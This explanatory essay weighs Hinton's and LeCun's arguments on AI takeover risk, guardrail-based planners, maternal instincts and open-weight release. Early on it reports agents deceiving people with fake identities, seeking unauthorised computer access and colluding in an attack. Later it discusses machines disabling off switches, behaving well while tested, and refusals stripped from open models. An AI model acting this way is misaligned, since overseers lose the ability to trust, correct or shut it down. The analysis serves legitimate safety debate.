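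The incidents bear most directly on Hinton's first and third premises. Agents formed subgoals nobody had given them, and they discovered that access to other computers would help. The evidence for the second premise is thinner, because these agents wanted access for only a few days, to pass a test. Cotra thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She reasons that another equal jump in ambition, cooperation and deceit could lead agents to hide inside an AI company and gradually take it over. She may be right, but there is no scale for measuring how close an incident is to a takeover, and she says these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. The model with the fake identities showed a willingness to deceive people, but this isn't evidence that it could talk them out of using an off switch.

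One finding fits neither man's account well. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the rest, and several that volunteered ended their runs early. Neither an agent with a drive to survive nor one concerned only with its assigned task would do that. Cotra says agents often helped their "peers" when their own task gained nothing from it. They may have picked up the habit from human writing or in training, but nobody seems to have designed it. This is awkward for LeCun's third premise, at least for language models, because their designers set the training but did not choose the dispositions it produced.

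LeCun can answer that this is a flaw in language models, and that he would build a different kind of machine. His assurance that people won't build a system once they realise it is unsafe is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May, two months before the attack, and the tests continued. In late September the company disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it added extra safeguards, according to Ma.

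## Guardrail objectives and maternal instincts as ways to keep machines safe

LeCun proposes replacing language models with what he calls "objective-driven" machines, which would choose their actions by planning. Their designers would build safety rules, or guardrails, into the planning. Hinton doubts that rules can constrain a machine much cleverer than the people who wrote them. Since August 2025 he has argued for building machines that care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

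### How an objective-driven system chooses what to do

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the design as a loop. Each time round, the system goes through six steps:

1. An encoder turns what the sensors pick up into a description of the present state of the world, s₀.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
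4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, low for good and high for bad, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the proposed actions to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 run again until it finds no better plan.
6. The system carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and starts over.

Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, to control machines for decades. In LeCun's version, the system learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

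The cost in step 4 has two parts. One is the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and LeCun compares to pain and hunger. He insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change it, because otherwise the machine's behaviour could drift. The other is the critic, a trained network that estimates intrinsic costs further ahead than the system can practically simulate.

LeCun's later talks put more stress on safety. In slides for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", meaning without relying on further training to correct a finished model. By April 2026, in a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, had separated the task cost T, which scores the final state, from guardrail costs G, which score the predicted states along the way. If λ is the weight on the guardrails,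 the system looks for the actions that give the lowest value of

J = T(sₙ) + λ[G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)]

Guardrail objectives have an advantage over training a language model to refuse dangerous requests. The model's refusals are reliable only for requests that resemble those in its training, whereas a planner scores every plan against its guardrails before acting, even in unfamiliar situations. Designers could also add a guardrail without retraining the rest of the system.

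One of the Brown slides shows how a system would plan a journey from LeCun's office at New York University to Paris. The upper level sets the goal of reaching the airport, the lower level breaks that into going down to the street and finding a taxi, and each level has its own guardrails. Hinton uses nearly the same journey to explain subgoals. LeCun's machine would form subgoals all the time, so its safety would depend on the guardrails blocking the bad ones.

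### Two ways to carry a knife

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife across the room. Plan A takes the direct route and has a task cost of 10, but the blade passes close to someone standing at the sink, which counts as a violation of 1. Plan B goes round the table, has a task cost of 14 and endangers nobody.

| Rule | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | The robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight of 3 | 10 + 3 × 1 = 13 | 14 | A |
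| Penalty weight of 5 | 10 + 5 × 1 = 15 | 14 | B |
| Hard constraint: no violations | Not allowed | 14 | B |
| Penalty weight of 5, but the world model wrongly puts the chance of harm at one half | 10 + 5 × 0.5 = 12.5 | 14 | A |

The detour worsens the robot's task score by 4, so the robot will take it only if the expected penalty for the harm is more than 4. If the world model gives the harm a probability p, the weight has to be more than 4/p, which is 8 when p is one half. A weight that is safe with an accurate model can therefore be too low with one that underestimates the probability of harm. The weight also has to grow with the detour's effect on the task score. If the detour worsened the score by 4,000, a weight of 5 would not make the robot take it.

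A hard constraint is better in this respect, because it rules out a violation however much the plan would save on the task. But it applies only to harm that the world model predicts, and when the prediction is a probability, the designer has to choose a limit. With a limit of zero, the robot would never move, since every plan carries some risk. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would reject plan A if the predicted risk were 50 per cent, but accept it if the model wrongly predicted a risk of 0.5 per cent.

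It isn't clear whether LeCun intends guardrails to be costs or hard constraints, because his Brown slides call them both "costs" and "constraints". The 2022 formula adds up all the costs, each with its own weight, and a module called the configurator adjusts those weights to suit the task. The weights can therefore change even though the intrinsic costs are fixed. If the configurator lowered a weight from 5 to 3, the knife would go past the person at the sink, even though no guardrail had been altered. LeCun could solve this problem by keeping the safety weights constant or by using hard constraints throughout.

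A harder problem comes from the fast mode that the 2022 design includes because planning is slow. In this mode, a trained network goes straight from perception to action without using the world model or the cost. The network learns by imitating the system's own careful plans, so it would follow the guardrails only as far as it had learned them from those examples. LeCun's design was supposed to avoid this weakness.

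### Hinton's mothers and babies

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that the AI companies' plan to keep people dominant over AI would not work, because much smarter systems would find ways round any restriction. He knew of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Fortune, 2025). Evolution has given mothers instincts that make a baby's cries hard to ignore, and Hinton wants developers to build similar instincts into AI before it surpasses people. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. According to Entrepreneur, he admitted that he didn't know how to build in such instincts technically.

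A machine clever enough to rewrite its own code could remove its maternal instinct. Hinton answered at Ai4 that most of these artificial mothers wouldn't want to, "because they don't want us to die". An agent judges any change to itself by its current goals, so a machine that cares about people has reason to keep caring, because it can predict that they would be worse off if it stopped. But the same reasoning, which also makes self-preservation a subgoal, would preserve a mistake. If developers aimed at people's welfare and got a machine that cared about people looking happy, it would have just as much reason to keep that goal.

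Hinton sounded less sure at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to modify its own code. He still thought they had to try, telling the *Telegraph* there, "And if we don't do that, we're toast."

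Hinton's claim to have found the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is too strong. In an earlier post quoted by Futurism, LeCun pointed out that political, business and military leaders often direct people smarter than themselves. But a minister's advisers are only somewhat smarter than the minister, who can also sack them, so such cases are weak evidence that people could control machines far smarter than anyone.

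The baby's control is also narrower than Hinton's phrase suggests. A baby can get its mother to feed it at night, but it can't decide where the family lives, and a mother who thinks it needs an injection doesn't ask its permission. Hinton is in effect proposing a takeover by machines that care about us. Magdaleno (2026), in *KI als Mutter*, a German-language report from Tenerife, likewise stresses that his model is a mother and not an obedient assistant. Such a takeover would avoid extinction, and Hinton evidently thinks it is the best outcome available. But babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, which his proposal doesn't appear to offer humans.

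Some human mothers neglect or abandon their babies, but the species survives because each failure affects one family. If one mother in a thousand fails, one baby in a thousand suffers. The same failure rate in a single AI system that looks after everybody, or in many copies of one system, is a one in a thousand chance that everybody suffers.

### "A simplified version"

In a LinkedIn reply the same week, LeCun wrote that "Geoff is basically proposing a simplified version of what I've been saying," according to midian182's TechSpot article *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He would hard-wire AI systems so they could only pursue objectives people gave them, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple, lower-level rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers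 to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm when people are near, especially if you are holding a kitchen knife.

LeCun called these guardrails the machine's equivalent of instincts. He added that the parental instincts of people and many other species extend to helpless or cute creatures of other kinds, even ones they might otherwise eat. This is less comforting than he seems to have intended, because most people feel tender towards lambs and many of them still eat lamb.

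LeCun is right about the form of the two proposals. He and Hinton both want to build in the machine's motives from the start, instead of restraining a machine that is trying to do something else. In September 2026 Hinton told CNN that an AI would have to love us more than itself, as ZN.ua's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»* reports. In LeCun's formula, this means that the term for people's welfare has to outweigh the machine's other terms, just as λ had to be more than 4 in the kitchen example.

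But they disagree about who would be in charge. The phrase "simplified version" is misleading here, because Hinton had just said that submission would fail. LeCun has not changed his position. In LeCun and Manyika, he compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who may be better at science than their employers, and says "we will still be their boss".

A submissive machine told to switch itself off would do so, but a maternal one would have to consider whether people would be safe without it. If it concludes that they wouldn't be, it has the same reason to disable the switch as the agent that was told to keep a website running. The gain from disabling the switch is still q(a − b), where q is the chance of being switched off, but a and b now measure people's welfare with the machine on and off. Caring about people therefore removes the machine's motive to harm them but not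 its motive to stay in control. Hinton seems to accept this. In the CNN interview, he commented on a bill to give the US government an emergency off switch for AI systems, and said that such a switch would not protect people in the long run. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that an attempt to fast-track the bill in the Senate failed that week, when one Republican senator objected to a fellow Republican's bill.

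The submission guardrail is not enough alone, because people give conflicting orders and some of them are criminals. A machine that obeyed everyone would help a poisoner unless the empathy guardrail overrode the order. LeCun therefore needs both guardrails and a rule for which prevails when they conflict. If empathy always prevails, the machine is close to the maternal AI that Hinton proposes, whereas if submission always prevails, its safety depends on who owns it.

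### Writing kindness down as a cost

The two men also differ about how much remains to be discovered. Hinton says he doesn't know how to build a caring machine. LeCun told an audience that built-in guardrails would make AI safe by construction, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Unlike Hinton, LeCun has an architecture with a place for his safeguards, but he has published very little about what the guardrails should be.

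A rule about knives is fairly easy to write because it depends on the distance between a blade and a person, but empathy is much harder to specify. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests in a few phrases that a machine could find people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on making brain-like AI safe, tried to fill in the details in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He guessed that developers would pay people to watch video from a robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether anyone nearby was happy, praising the robot or in pain. The developers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

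Byrnes then described a scene that would get nearly perfect ratings, in which the machine has strapped people to beds and given them endless heroin, and they keep thanking it in their delirium. He argues that the proposal gives no strong reason to think a machine wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would. The same 2022 paper lists hunger, pain and curiosity as possible intrinsic costs, and Byrnes notes that each would give the machine a reason to seek control, for instance over its own electricity supply.

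LeCun could reply that no engineer would install such a crude measure of kindness, and Byrnes admits that he may have guessed the details wrong. But someone would still have to specify a better measure. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains somehow produce kindness, though that kindness might depend on growing up in a human body among other people. He would stop the rest of the research programme until someone finds a solution. That demand is reasonable for a machine that might surpass everyone, though it would be extreme for a robot that moves boxes.

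### A planner that finds the gaps

A better planner needs a guardrail with fewer errors, because its search is more likely to find a dangerous plan that the guardrail misses. Suppose a guardrail misses one dangerous plan in 10,000, at random. A weak planner that considers 100 dangerous plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that the guardrail misses. A planner that considers 100,000 will find about ten, and if any of them scores better on the task objective than the safe plans do, the planner will choose it.

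LeCun's preferred method of search makes this worse. The planner can use backpropagation to adjust its actions and reduce the total cost, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Researchers use much the same technique to fool image classifiers, altering a picture slightly in the way that most changes the network's answer. Byrnes gives a toy example of a machine whose kindness score rises when it watches films of happy people. It starts editing its own films and finds that some odd textures raise the score far higher than any real happiness could. He considered adding a penalty for plans unlike anything in the machine's experience, but thought the obvious versions would also stop it from learning or inventing anything.

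A reader of Byrnes's article objected that the cost module would read the world model's internal description of events, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help. But the description changes as the world model learns, while LeCun says the intrinsic cost must never change, so a frozen guardrail could later be reading numbers whose meaning had shifted. Another reader suggested slowing the world model's learning, or updating it only between versions, so that people could check the guardrails each time. That seems workable, though the machine would adapt slowly.

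Keeping the guardrails unchanged also depends on computer security, because a module is immutable only if the machine can't access the memory where it is stored. LeCun blamed the escapes of 2026 on poor security at the laboratories. Those laboratories, or more secure ones, would have to protect his guardrails from a far more capable machine.

### Training care and checking it

Hinton's proposal would also face most of these difficulties, because developers would still need some signal of care to train on. They can already make a chatbot sound caring by having people rate its answers, but this rewards whatever people rate as caring, which may include flattery.

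Checking the result would be harder still. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. For a rate below one in a million, the tester would need about three million. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like the tests, in which people could still switch the system off. A system that looked after people because it depended on them would pass every test. So might one that recognised the tests, a problem the blackmail experiments had already raised. Researchers would need to read a system's motives from its internal workings, and nobody can yet do that reliably for something as complicated as care.

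新浪网's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that humanity is finished once a superintelligent AI's concern for itself outweighs its protection of people. If he is right, developers would have to show that a machine cares more about protecting people than about itself, and that this will remain true.

### What engineers have built by late 2026

The planning part of LeCun's design exists in an early form. His Brown slides list several systems that plan with a world model, including DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and Meta's robot-arm model, V-JEPA 2. The DINO-WM slide shows a single objective, minimizing the distance between the predicted final state and the target, and no guardrail. None of the systems in the slides has a guardrail for submission or empathy.

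*Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reviews the field and notes that a planner may struggle to find a good plan even when the world model's predictions are accurate. Some newer systems, such as AdaJEPA, also adjust the world model while it is in use, which could cause a frozen guardrail to misinterpret the model's output.

Research on guardrail objectives has begun with collision avoidance. *JEPA-Shield* (November 2026) starts from the problem in the last row of the knife table. A network can estimate a plan's safety from the world model's predictions, but the estimate combines errors in those predictions with the network's own errors in judging what is safe. A good safety score therefore doesn't prove that the robot will avoid an obstacle.

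The method first freezes the world model. One added network converts the model's predictions into physical movements, and another identifies unsafe regions from the camera image. Before accepting a plan, the system allows for prediction error using conformal prediction, which bases a safety margin on the size of earlier errors. For example, if 95 per cent of earlier predictions were within four centimetres of the true position, the robot stays an extra four centimetres away from unsafe regions.

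A safety margin works well against ordinary errors in a world model. But it is reliable only while new situations resemble those in which the engineers measured the errors, and a planner that searches hard enough may find situations that don't. A margin also requires a measurable quantity such as distance, and nobody knows how to measure empathy that way.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", in a statement that Conffab reproduces. Its intended uses include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. Guardrails suit a chemical plant well because engineers know which pressures and temperatures are dangerous. LeCun's approach may make such machines safer than a language model in the same job without settling whether AI could cause human extinction.

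### Jet engines and second chances

LeCun responds to complaints that all this is unfinished by arguing that engineers never make a technology safe before they build it. They made turbojets reliable by improving them repeatedly, and he expects AI to develop the same way. He accepts that mistakes may hurt people, as they did with cars and aircraft, but not that they could wipe out humanity. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he added at the 2026 VivaTech conference in Paris that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too.

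Hinton's objection is that a takeover allows no second attempt. Repeated improvement works only if people survive the failures they learn from. Let n be the number of serious failures that engineers need before they get the design right, and f the chance that any one failure is irreversible. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ

Engineers made jets safer by learning from crashes, none of which could have ended humanity. If making AI safe takes 20 such lessons, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 18 per cent. For the total to stay at the 0.01 per cent attributed to LeCun, the chance per lesson would have to be about one in 200,000.

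Nobody knows what f is, and it probably rises as machines become more capable. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure that people survived easily. Hinton expects a larger one. According to Kennedy, he told Channel 4 News in November 2026 that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming. After the real Chernobyl disaster, Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, which is the process LeCun has in mind. Hinton's prediction therefore somewhat supports the idea that a serious warning would come before a takeover.

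The warnings help only if weaker machines fail in the same way as stronger ones. An early jet engine with a bad turbine blade broke whether or not anyone was watching. A machine that detected it was too weak to resist its developers might behave well until it was strong enough, and they would learn nothing from its good behaviour. Engine makers also have a test that AI developers lack. Before regulators certify a new engine, its maker breaks off a fan blade at full speed on the ground to show that the casing will hold the pieces. Developers can test an AI in a closed environment, but one of the failures they worry about is that the AI will escape from it.

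The comparison with jets also supports more regulation than LeCun's use of it might suggest, since an airline can't carry passengers in a new aircraft solely on the manufacturer's assurance that it is safe. In a podcast interview on 6 October 2026, Hinton said companies should have to prove to an independent body that a powerful model is safe before releasing it, as they do with a new drug. In the same month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin. In the talk that Digital Watch summarises, LeCun also expected safety to come from careful engineering and regulation, so he and Hinton are closer on this than their language suggests.

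They disagree much more about how much time there is. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that Hinton thinks people may have only a year or two left to prepare. The first jet airliner entered service in 1952, and fatal crashes were still common in the 1970s, even after investigators had spent twenty years learning from them.

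## Whether powerful models should be released openly

The guardrails LeCun proposes and the maternal instincts Hinton proposes would only work if they stayed in a model after its release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. LeCun still wants powerful models published because he thinks control of AI by a few companies is the greater danger. Hinton has called for a ban on publishing the biggest models.

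### Weights, source code and research papers

Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are available only through a website, an app or a programming interface (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an *MIT Technology Review* article). The company that runs a closed model can therefore screen requests, shut down accounts and withdraw the model.

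LeCun and many others call openly released models "open source", but these models are only loosely comparable to open-source software. A programmer can read source code and trace a fault to a particular line, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers. Most companies that publish weights don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't rebuild the model.

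LeCun and Hinton have both published their research throughout their careers, but they disagree about releasing the weights of powerful models. Someone who reads a paper on how to build a model still needs the chips, the data and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to build it, whereas someone who downloads the weights gets the finished model.

### "Let's open source nuclear weapons too"

At the end of October 2023, LeCun asked on X whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He was suggesting that no machine could take over the world if everyone else had an equally good one. Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, "so it should all be OK". LeCun answered that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe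 out entire cities" and said he didn't see the relevance, Benzinga reports. Around the same time, he complained of technology leaders who thought it acceptable to build such systems themselves but "not okay if the populace does it", according to VentureBeat, and he accused Hinton of inadvertently helping companies close off research.

LeCun's Skynet argument has some force when the threat is a single system far ahead of all others. It is weaker if the many systems are copies of one model, since they would share its faults. They might also cooperate with each other, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The argument doesn't help much when the threat is a person who uses AI to design a virus, because the virus would infect people rather than their AI systems.

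### LeCun's argument for open release

LeCun's case has four premises:

1. People will get most of their information through AI assistants.
2. If a few companies control those assistants, democracy and cultural diversity are in danger.
3. Open models prevent this, because anyone can adapt them, and they improve because many people examine them.
4. Present models add little to what wrongdoers can already find.

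In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". Someone who believes that can support open release even if it leads to a good deal of misuse.

At VivaTech in 2026, LeCun said that every model has a bias, as every newspaper does, and that without a variety of assistants "democracy is in big trouble", according to French Tech Journal. He also worries that assistants built only in the United States and China would narrow the world's culture and languages, as G20 Interfaith's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* reports. That June, the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, which it could do only because the models were closed. LeCun compared the block to banning the printing press, according to Kitson's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos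 bans* (2026).

The first half of the third premise is sound. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can run an open model privately and adapt it, that the provider can't change or withdraw it, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. The claim about many eyes is weaker, because although outsiders can test an open model and publish its faults, nobody can correct the copies already on other people's computers.

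Openly released models also depend on companies that pay to train them. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". If the public's choice of assistants depends on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing models, power is still fairly concentrated.

Past evidence supports LeCun's fourth premise. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model, warning that people might use it to flood the internet with fake news. Cornell University researchers later measured how credible the model's text was on a ten-point scale. A half-size version that was already public scored 6.72 and the full one 6.91, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), a Chinese news report. In 2024 a RAND Corporation study found that teams planning a biological attack did no better with an LLM than with the internet alone.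 But the premise is about present models, so it has to be tested again with each new one.

### Hinton's argument against it

Hinton argues that only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, which keeps the most capable systems away from criminals and small terrorist groups. In his view, publishing the weights removes this barrier because retraining a finished model costs very little. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down* that he has compared publishing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops.

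Hinton is right that retraining a released model takes far less computing than training it from scratch. Meta used about 6.4 million hours of chip time to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research removed its trained refusals in half an hour on a single chip.

Retraining of this kind only uncovers abilities that the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from gaining such abilities by filtering texts about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. The method is also unlikely to work for hacking, since finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing good programs.

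Hinton's last premise is that release is permanent. Suppose 10,000 people download a model that turns out to be dangerous, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting it. The chance that no copy survives is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A nuclear weapon has almost no peaceful use, while most people use AI models for harmless work. LeCun made this point badly in his 2023 reply by appealing to what a designer intends, which doesn't limit what a buyer does. Enriched uranium would be a better comparison, since it can fuel a power station or a bomb. At the Ai4 conference in August 2026, with Hinton on the panel, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li noted that nuclear physicists publish openly while governments control the uranium. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that she offered this as a reason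 not to treat open and closed as the only choices. Her example can also be read in Hinton's favour, because the published physics corresponds to research papers, while the controlled uranium corresponds to model weights, which are expensive to make and ready to use.

The balance between attack and defence favours LeCun more. A model that finds flaws in software can also help to fix them, whereas owning a bomb doesn't stop someone else's bomb. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Hugging Face said it could detect the July 2026 attack only by using a Chinese open model, after a closed one had refused to help.

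Defenders are slow, however. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to learn what was broken. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Defense is harder in biology, because a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to give to everyone, while a software company can send out a fix overnight.

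Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they have kept the number low by controlling materials and signing treaties. Many more organisations can train a strong AI model, and only one of them has to publish it for others to get it. If ten developers can build a model of a given ability, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A ban in one country would make little difference to that chance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in 2025, LeCun said it showed open models catching up with closed ones, not China catching up with America. Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons therefore supports an international agreement better than a national ban.

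Releasing a model openly is harder to reverse than building nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled the six nuclear bombs it had built, and inspectors confirmed this, but no inspector could confirm that everyone had deleted their copies of a released model.

### How far behind open models are, and who uses them

When open models are close behind closed ones, people can choose an open assistant without giving up much, which supports LeCun's argument. Hinton's concern is that dangerous abilities then soon reach people whom no company can monitor.

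AISI estimates the gap between open and closed models by finding the older closed model that an open one matches. It gave models 70 hacking tasks and simulated networks to break into, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares general ability. The most recent test is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026.

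| Source | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
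| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published in November | About 5 months |

When the leading models are improving fast, a model only months behind can be much less capable. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that in July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a hacking score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the best US models. By December, Kimi K3's successor had matched a leading closed model from June on three of AISI's simulated networks.

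AISI calls the gap preparation time for defenders. An organisation that needs longer than the gap to secure its systems against a new kind of attack is exposed for the difference. Using AISI's July figures, a hospital that needs a year would be exposed for between five and eight months. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long attempt on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

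Open models are used mostly by developers and businesses that want cheap models they can adapt. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reported in late 2025 that open models handled about a third of its traffic. That figure probably overstates their share of all use, because few ordinary chatbot users go through such a service. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese developers' models had overtaken American ones on Hugging Face, with about 17 per cent of downloads compared with 16 per cent. Armies are among the least welcome users. In 2024, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of the company's early Llama models for intelligence work.

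### What open models add to attacks

Open models now give attackers substantial help with hacking. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, which one specialist thought was a first for a Chinese laboratory. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, then found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in that result. But AISI, which has no such commercial interest, had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models; when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers just asked again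 a few times.

Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. But unlike the developer of an openly released model, Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts once it noticed them.

Large-scale harm is harder to find. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his earlier views after "Black October", a run of serious software flaws disclosed that autumn. He thinks the risks of AI hacking have begun to materialise. He also reports that more people are working to repair the internet's software, though the emergency teams are strained. But a flaw can be disclosed without having been used in an attack, and nobody has shown how much open models contributed to these disclosures.

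The evidence on biology is mixed. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, and noted that anyone running an open model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. In a 2025 test by the non-profit SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on practical virology questions, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

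In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether LLMs help people do laboratory work, rather than just answer questions. It had 153 novices attempt the steps involved in producing a virus. Of those with LLMs, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, though the LLM group did somewhat better on most individual steps. This is fairly good evidence for LeCun's fourth premise as it applied to novices in 2025. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

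### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Hinton and LeCun took opposite sides on SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage
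- be able to shut down every copy under their control
- hire outside auditors from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers.

Hinton said the bill took "a very sensible approach", and in August he, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. LeCun wrote on X that "regulating basic technology will put an end to innovation". According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he had taken the same position in an interview with *Wired* the year before. He opposed regulating AI research and development, and said that companies using AI would have to follow their own industries' existing rules.

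The bill would have allowed open release but made it riskier for the developer. The duty of care extended to versions that other people made by cheap retraining, so a company would have had to consider what its model could do once its refusals were removed. Amendments reduced this risk by exempting copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule and by making anyone who spent over $10 million on retraining responsible for the result. The bill would not have covered any model that Meta, LeCun's employer, had already released, though it might have covered the next one. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under the threshold.

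Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. His objection was close to LeCun's reasoning, although Newsom added that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no shutdown rule and does not require audits, and companies can still publish their models' weights.

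### Tapestry and the positions of late 2026

LeCun now wants to broaden who trains AI models as well as who can download them. In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry with LeCun as its chief science adviser. The project aims to let countries and institutions train a leading open model together without handing over their data. LeCun had been unable to persuade Meta's leadership to support the idea, according to a transcript of his United Nations keynote in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026).

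The method is federated training. Every site starts with the same weights and trains them on its own texts, then sends back the changed weights and keeps the texts. In the standard version, a coordinator averages the results, giving more weight to sites with more data. If site i has nᵢ examples and ends with weights wᵢ, the new shared weights are

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …)/(n₁ + n₂ + …)

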